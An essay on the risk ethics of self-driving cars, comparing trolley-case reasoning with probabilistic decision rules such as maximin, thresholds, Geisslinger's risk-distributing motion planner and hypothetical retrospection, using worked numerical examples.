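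*The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* argues that known-outcome dilemmas assume a collision is certain and address only its severity, while engineers concentrate on making collisions less probable. Neither approach deals adequately with ordinary manoeuvres, each of which moves risk from some road users to others.

Two early crashes give the critics some support, because a better moral rule would not have prevented either one. Nyholm recalls that a Tesla driver died in 2016 when the car, in its "autopilot" mode, failed to distinguish a white truck from the bright sky. That same year a Google car collided with a bus, and the company promised to make its cars better at predicting what buses do.

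Keeling accepts many of these facts but denies that they make trolley cases irrelevant. He compares the cases to the ideal gas law, *PV* = *nRT*. No real gas is ideal, yet the law describes the behavior of many real gases. In the same way, a trolley case can isolate one morally relevant feature, such as the difference between killing and letting die, even if no car ever meets such a case. The comparison is a little generous, because physicists have measured where the gas law breaks down, but nobody has measured how well a verdict about a certain death carries over to a 5% risk of death.

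Nyholm and Smids have shown that cars need credences, or degrees of belief about what will happen. The most important reply is that expected utility is no use until someone has settled what utility is. Trolley cases can still help to decide what value to give each possible outcome.

Keeling concedes that there is a decisive objection to using algorithms in cars that take a trolley case as input and return the permitted actions, partly because even the number of people involved may be uncertain. Himmelreich claims that the real question is political, since people disagree about morality and need a compromise. Keeling agrees that a rule must be broadly acceptable to society, but replies that if society settled on an immoral rule, there would still be a reason to reject it.

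*Autonomous Vehicles Business Ethics and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* also denies that certainty makes a fundamental difference. Settling the certain case first can help, and philosophers can add probabilities to a trolley case. In one example, a bus with a driver and 30 passengers has strayed into a self-driving car's lane on a cliff road. If the car stays in its lane, the bus driver will almost certainly swerve back, with a 90% chance of going over the edge and killing everyone on board, or about 28 expected deaths. If the car drives into the cliff wall, its one occupant has a 10% chance of dying, and the bus has a 99% chance of continuing safely. The moral question is still how much danger the occupant should face for other people's sake.

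By 2023, Nyholm himself had come to think that comparing real crashes with trolley cases is useful at least indirectly, because working out the differences shows what matters in real crashes. That seems right, but it doesn't settle whether we can take the value of each outcome from trolley cases and simply discount it by its probability, since that depends on the moral rule.

### Where the rules split

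Under certainty, a harm is just a number. Under risk, a rule can use either the harm each person should expect or the harm each person might end up with. With a 70% chance of hitting the cyclist, the results are these:

| Rule | Using expected harm | Using the worst possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Least total harm | Cyclist (63, against 140 and 160) | Cyclist (90, against 140 and 160) |
| Maximin | Cyclist (63, against 70 and 80) | Barrier (70, against 80 and 90) |
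| Weakest complaint | Cyclist (63, against 70 and 80) | Barrier (70, against 80 and 90) |
| Limited aggregation with an 80% cut-off | Cyclist | Barrier |

In this example, the least-total-harm rule gives the same answer either way, but maximin does not. The expected-harm version of maximin changes from "barrier" to "cyclist" when the chance of hitting the cyclist falls below 78%, because 0.78 × 90 is about 70.

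Limited aggregation is even more sensitive to whether the car uses expected or possible harms. The largest expected harm is 80, so with an 80% cut-off a harm must reach 64 to count. The cyclist's expected harm of 63 is just too low, so "cyclist" scores zero. If the car uses possible harms instead, it chooses "barrier", as it does under certainty.

Both versions of maximin have problems. The version based on possible results ignores how probable they are, so a one-in-a-million chance of hitting the cyclist would count as much as a certainty. In real traffic it would often fail to distinguish between options, because almost any manoeuvre could kill somebody, giving every option a worst result of 100. A designer could program the car to ignore very improbable results, but would have to choose the cutoff.

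The expected-harm version avoids this by treating a 70% chance of an injury of severity 90 as a certain injury of severity 63, which nobody will suffer. Leben's algorithm is an expected-harm version because it compares chances of survival.

### One named victim or a lottery

Suppose a machine must cause one death among five people. Under one policy, person A always dies. Under the other, the machine draws lots, so each person has a 20% chance of dying.

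Someone who takes an *ex ante* view judges the policies by the chances they give people beforehand. They would favour the lottery, because it keeps everyone's expected harm to 20 or less, whereas A's would be 100 under the other policy. Someone who takes an *ex post* view judges the policies by how people fare in the end. They would rank the two equally, because one person is dead and four are alive under either. Many people would side with A, who could complain of getting no chance to survive. The economist Peter Diamond used a similar case in 1967 to criticise Harsanyi's utilitarianism.

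The case is also a problem for Keeling. Every outcome contains one death, so if these deaths are equally bad, the two policies have the same expected utility. A defender could rescue the formula by using Keeling's broad definition of an outcome to count "died after a fair draw" as better than "died without ever having a chance". But this difference is a fact about probabilities, and a case where every action has one known outcome could not reveal it. Keeling's claim that utility should track the same properties with or without risk is therefore too strong.

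The ex ante view also has an awkward case. A failing drone might be able to either bruise one known person, for a harm of 1, or crash into a crowd of 1,000, where it is certain to kill one person, for a harm of 100. If everyone in the crowd is equally likely to be the victim, each has an expected harm of only 0.1. Maximin over expected harms therefore sends the drone into the crowd, giving a certain death little weight because nobody knows in advance who will die.

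A better version of maximin finds the worst-off person's harm in each possible world and then averages it across worlds. The crowd scores 100 and the bruise scores 1, so the drone causes the bruise. In the running example, the scores are 63 for "cyclist", 70 for "barrier" and 80 for "brake", so the car steers towards the cyclist. This version accounts for probability without discounting a certain death when the risk is divided among many people. It still treats A's death and the lottery as equally bad, but a designer could use ex ante fairness to break the tie.

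It also matters how long before the crash the risks are judged. When engineers write the rule, nobody knows who the cyclist will be. A second before the crash, the cyclist has a 70% chance of injury and the others can escape. Nyholm recounts a case imagined by the philosopher Frances Kamm, in which the programmers of a self-driving ambulance must decide whether it should always rush dying patients to hospital, even if that means hitting pedestrians, or never do so.

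Suppose that in a town of 100,000 people the rushing ambulance would save 50 patients a year and kill 5 pedestrians. If everyone is equally likely to be a patient or a pedestrian, the policy lowers each person's yearly risk of death by 45 in 100,000. Everyone then has a reason to accept it in advance, though a pedestrian in front of the ambulance has a strong reason to object. Since people write rules for cars long before any crash, there is a good case for judging the rules by the reasons people have at that earlier point.

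But people's chances are seldom equal even then. *Autonomous Vehicles Business Ethics and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* expects that wealthier people will be the main users of self-driving cars at first, so cars that put their occupants first would shift danger onto poorer people in ordinary cars. In one of its cases, a small car has stopped across a country road and a self-driving SUV cannot stop in time. The SUV has three options:

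| Option | SUV occupant | Two people in the small car |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | Probably a minor injury, with a 10% chance of a moderately serious one | Passenger almost certainly killed, driver probably injured |
| Hit a concrete wall | 30% chance of serious injury, 2% chance of death | Unhurt |
| Cross to the far shoulder | 90% chance of no injury, 10% chance of a minor one | 70% chance that an oncoming truck hits them, and then a 90% chance that both die |

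An SUV that puts its occupant first would cross to the far shoulder, the option with the most expected deaths (about 0.7 × 0.9 × 2 = 1.26, compared with 0.02 for the wall). In a single crash, this is a harsh choice between three people. When every SUV in a fleet makes it, one group in society becomes safer at another's expense, and a designer who considers crashes one at a time could easily miss this.

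### How much risk a prohibition allows

A constraint is simple to apply when outcomes are known, because an option either breaks it or does not. Nyholm and Smids show why it is harder to apply under risk. Many people may think it wrong for the car to hit the elderly pedestrian to save five passengers if this is certain to kill him. If the chance of killing him is only 1%, many of the same people might think the car should swerve.

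Keeling's approach would build the constraint into the utility function. Suppose each death costs 1, and killing somebody costs a further *k*. If it is wrong to kill one person for certain to save five, then 1 + *k* must be more than 5, so *k* is more than 4. When the chance of killing the pedestrian is *p*, the car may swerve if

*p* (1 + *k*) < 5

If *k* is 9, the car may swerve when *p* is below 50%, but if *k* is 49, it may swerve only when *p* is below 10%. Both values fit the original trolley verdict, which requires only that *k* be above 4.

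A designer could estimate *k* by asking how many lives would justify killing one person for certain. If the answer is 50, *k* is 49, and the limit in the pedestrian case should be 10%. Known-outcome cases can therefore determine the limit for someone whose constraint has a finite weight. They fail for someone who would never kill one person to save any number, because *k* is then infinite and the formula gives a limit of zero, which rules out any risk of killing, however small.

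*Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) reports the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's view that forbidding any action that might break a rule is too restrictive. A car that accepted no risk of a collision could not drive at all, which engineers call the "freezing robot problem".

The usual alternative is a threshold, so that an action breaks the constraint only if its chance of killing someone is above, say, 5%. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith showed in 2006 that thresholds create a different problem, because two actions can each fall below the threshold while the pair exceeds it. If a drone makes two deliveries, each with a 3% chance of killing a bystander, each delivery is allowed. But the chance that at least one of them kills somebody is 1 − 0.97², or 5.9%, so the two together are forbidden.

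A defender of thresholds could judge each flight separately, but then the threshold would not limit the total risk: 100 such flights would have a 95% chance of killing at least one person. Judging all the flights together would ground any large fleet, because even if each flight had only a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone, ten million flights would almost certainly kill at least one person. What the constraint allows therefore depends on what counts as one action.

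The limit could also depend on the benefit. For example, a rule might let a car redirect harm only if doing so prevents at least twice as much harm as it causes. The "cyclist" option failed this test when outcomes were certain. Its expected harm is now 63, less than half of the 160 it prevents, so it passes and the car steers towards the cyclist. The option passes once the chance of hitting the cyclist falls below 89%. Kolker and colleagues warn that a limit of this kind could turn into an elaborate form of utilitarianism. It is far from an absolute ban, but it still protects the cyclist more than adding up harms would.

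### A planner that distributes risk

Geisslinger and colleagues' motion planner combines several of these ideas in working software. Before it scores the possible paths, it sorts them into four levels of validity. A path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk drops to a lower level, and the car follows the best-scoring path in the highest level that contains any.

This sorting works as a constraint with a threshold. If overtaking a group of cyclists would be too risky, the car stays behind them, however much time it loses. If every path is too risky, the car must still take one, so the planner ignores comfort and progress and compares only the risks. The researchers leave the threshold for society to decide, but suggest today's level of safety with human drivers as a first indication.

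Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would cause. A neural network predicts where each road user will go, with a bell-shaped spread around the most likely path, and the planner uses this to calculate the probability. The harm comes from the researchers' injury formula. The chances of hitting the same person at successive moments are not independent, so the planner doesn't add them up. It takes the highest value along the path:

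R(*u*) = max (*p*(*u*) · H(*u*))

where *u* is the path. When the planner checks its own car against the threshold, it combines the risks from different collisions as 1 − Π(1 − R). Risks of 0.02 and 0.03, for example, combine to 0.049.

The ethical part of the cost is a weighted sum of four terms:

J = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

- The *Bayes* term, J_B, is the average risk over all road users. On its own, it would be the least-total-harm rule applied to expected harm.
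- The *equality* term, J_E, is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users.
- The *maximin* term, J_M, is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, regardless of its probability. The planner raises it to a power γ of at least 1, which makes it smaller.
- The *responsibility* term, J_R, is the sum of each person's risk multiplied by that person's responsibility for the danger. Subtracting it makes the planner less concerned about people who caused the danger.

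Breaking traffic rules is only one source of responsibility. Drivers of motor vehicles always bear a small amount because their vehicles' mass endangers others, and a driver who runs into the vehicle ahead bears more than the driver of that vehicle.

The subtraction works only if J_R is an average, like J_B, but the printed formula for J_R is a plain sum. With a sum over five road users, anyone with a responsibility above 0.2 would count negatively when the two terms are combined. The planner could then gain by endangering that person, which the researchers want to prevent.

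The table shows the other three terms applied to the running example, with harm on a scale from 0 to 1. Each of the five people counts as a road user, γ is 1, and the three terms have equal weights, as they did in the researchers' simulations.

| Term | Brake | Cyclist, certain to be hit | Cyclist, 70% chance | Barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Equality | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
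| Maximin | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Total cost | 1.60 | 1.44 | 1.28 | 1.40 |

If choosing "cyclist" is certain to hit the cyclist, the car chooses "barrier", which has a penalty of 1.40. If the chance of hitting the cyclist is 70%, the car chooses "cyclist" instead. The maximin term for "cyclist" stays at 0.90 because it does not depend on probability, but the other two terms fall enough to change the choice.

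The equality term has a serious fault, because the planner can reduce inequality by making someone worse off. Suppose two road users face risks of 0.02 and 0.10 on one path, and both face 0.10 on another. The worst possible injury is the same on both paths. The first path has an average risk of 0.06 and an inequality of 0.08, which add up to 0.14 with equal weights. The second has 0.10 and 0, so the planner chooses it for its lower total, although it is worse for one person and better for nobody. A designer could prevent this by first removing any path that is worse than another for someone and better for no one.

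Geisslinger and colleagues ran the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some taken from real traffic and others designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a "selfish" planner, which minimised only its own car's risk, and a "standard" planner, which ignored risk. They left out the responsibility term because the other simulated road users did not react to the car.

Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the ethical and selfish planners, which both considered risk, produced lower risks for everyone than the standard planner did. The two exposed their own cars to similar risks, but the ethical planner posed significantly lower risks to other people, especially pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users. Those vulnerable road users still faced higher risks than the car did, because a collision hurts them more.

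The harm in the simulated accidents broadly followed the same pattern, but the benefit to vulnerable road users was much less clear. The researchers attributed this to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of accidents. The results are good evidence that a planner can protect people outside the vehicle without making its passengers much worse off. They don't show that these particular terms or weights are fair, since the simulations tested one set of equal weights and the researchers don't settle which weights are right.

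### Whose estimate of the risk

In February 2026, Tolksdorf and colleagues objected that this planner considers risk only from the car's own point of view. Two road users in the same near-collision may face different risks because one is more likely to be seriously injured, or because they know different things about each other. For example, when a self-driving car overtakes through another driver's blind spot, the car can see that it has room to pull in, but the other driver doesn't know the car is there.

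The objection about injuries is overstated. Geisslinger and colleagues estimate each party's change in speed with

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) · √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

where *m* is mass, *v* is speed and α is the angle between the two directions of travel. If a 1.5-tonne car and a 15-tonne lorry meet head-on at 10 m/s each, the car's speed changes by about 18 m/s and the lorry's by less than 2 m/s. The formula therefore gives the people in the car a much higher risk. The objection about knowledge is fair, because the planner predicts what other people will do but not how well they can predict the car.

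Tolksdorf and colleagues' own planner estimates both. Nobody yet has good models of what other drivers expect, so the researchers set that uncertainty by hand at low, moderate or high. When the car had to merge between other vehicles, it accelerated into a narrow gap between the first two if the uncertainty was low. At moderate or high uncertainty, it slowed down and merged behind the second, where there was more room. At a T-junction, a car that considered only its own risk turned left ahead of an approaching vehicle, while one that considered everyone's risk waited.

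It is sensible to wait for someone who may not have seen you. But surprised drivers in these simulations could never brake suddenly or swerve, so the improvements the researchers report are in calculated risk. Measuring how many crashes the method prevents would require simulations in which drivers react.

A published comment on Geisslinger and colleagues' planner objects that its principles can directly oppose each other. This happens in the running example when the cyclist is certain to be hit: the Bayes and equality terms favour "cyclist", while the maximin term favours "barrier". The weights therefore determine the moral decision, though this is no reason to drop any of the terms.

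### Choosing what one could defend afterwards

Hansson proposes choosing under risk by *hypothetical retrospection* instead of relying on a single sum. The decision maker imagines each way an action could turn out and asks whether, looking back, she could still defend the choice given what she knew at the time. She seeks an action she could defend however it turned out.

Kolker and colleagues explain this with an example. You can have an apple or toss a coin, and heads wins a holiday in Hawaii. If you toss the coin and lose, you can still defend the choice, because you had a good chance of something far better than an apple. If you take the apple, you have to admit that you passed up that chance, so you should toss the coin.

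Their program turns the idea into two questions. To test one possible result of an action against a possible result of another action, it asks:

1. Did this result violate a moral principle that the other did not?
2. Did this action have a greater probability of violating that principle than the other action?

If both answers are yes, the result counts against the action. For a utilitarian principle, the program compares the utility of the two results and then the expected utility of the two actions. It selects an action with no results that count against it. If there is no such action, it selects the one most likely to have an acceptable result.

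The test case is a university library system that can recommend a useful book to a student on the night before an exam. The system knows about the book only from other students' borrowing records. The student has a 0.6 probability of using the book if it is recommended, and using it raises the chance of passing from 0.3 to 0.7. The overall chance of passing is therefore 0.54 with the recommendation and 0.3 without it. There is also a 5% chance that the other students find out that the system used their data.

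If passing is worth 1 and discovery is worth −1, the program recommends the book, which has an expected value of 0.49. If discovery is worth −5, the expected value of recommending it falls to 0.29, just below the 0.30 for silence, so the program stays silent. It also stays silent if it has to count a ban on misusing data alongside the value of passing, because every outcome of the recommendation breaks the ban, whereas silence is defensible in the 30% of cases in which the student passes anyway.

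In the running example, if the principle is the harm to the worst-off person, the procedure gives the same answer as the expected-harm version of maximin. If the car hits the cyclist, someone could object that hitting the barrier would have caused a worst injury of 70 instead of 90. The choice can be defended on the grounds that steering towards the cyclist had an expected worst injury of only 63.

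The procedure is much stricter under a ban on redirecting harm. Even a 1% chance of hitting the cyclist would count against swerving, because braking has no chance of breaking the ban. Braking is the only fully defensible option, so the car hits the two pedestrians. The second question compares probabilities regardless of their size, which brings back the intolerance of small risks that Hansson rejects.

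The program can also rank some values so far above others that no amount of a lower value can make up for a loss of a higher one. Kolker and colleagues admit that the program then prioritizes the higher value however improbable it is. If a designer ranked deaths above injuries in this way, a tiny difference in the chance of a death could outweigh any number of certain broken legs.

Retrospection has the advantage of producing an explanation that people can follow and dispute. But its standard is whether the decision maker could defend the choice, which is different from whether the injured person could accept it. The cyclist might agree that the car had a 30% chance of missing and still object to being the one who bore the risk.
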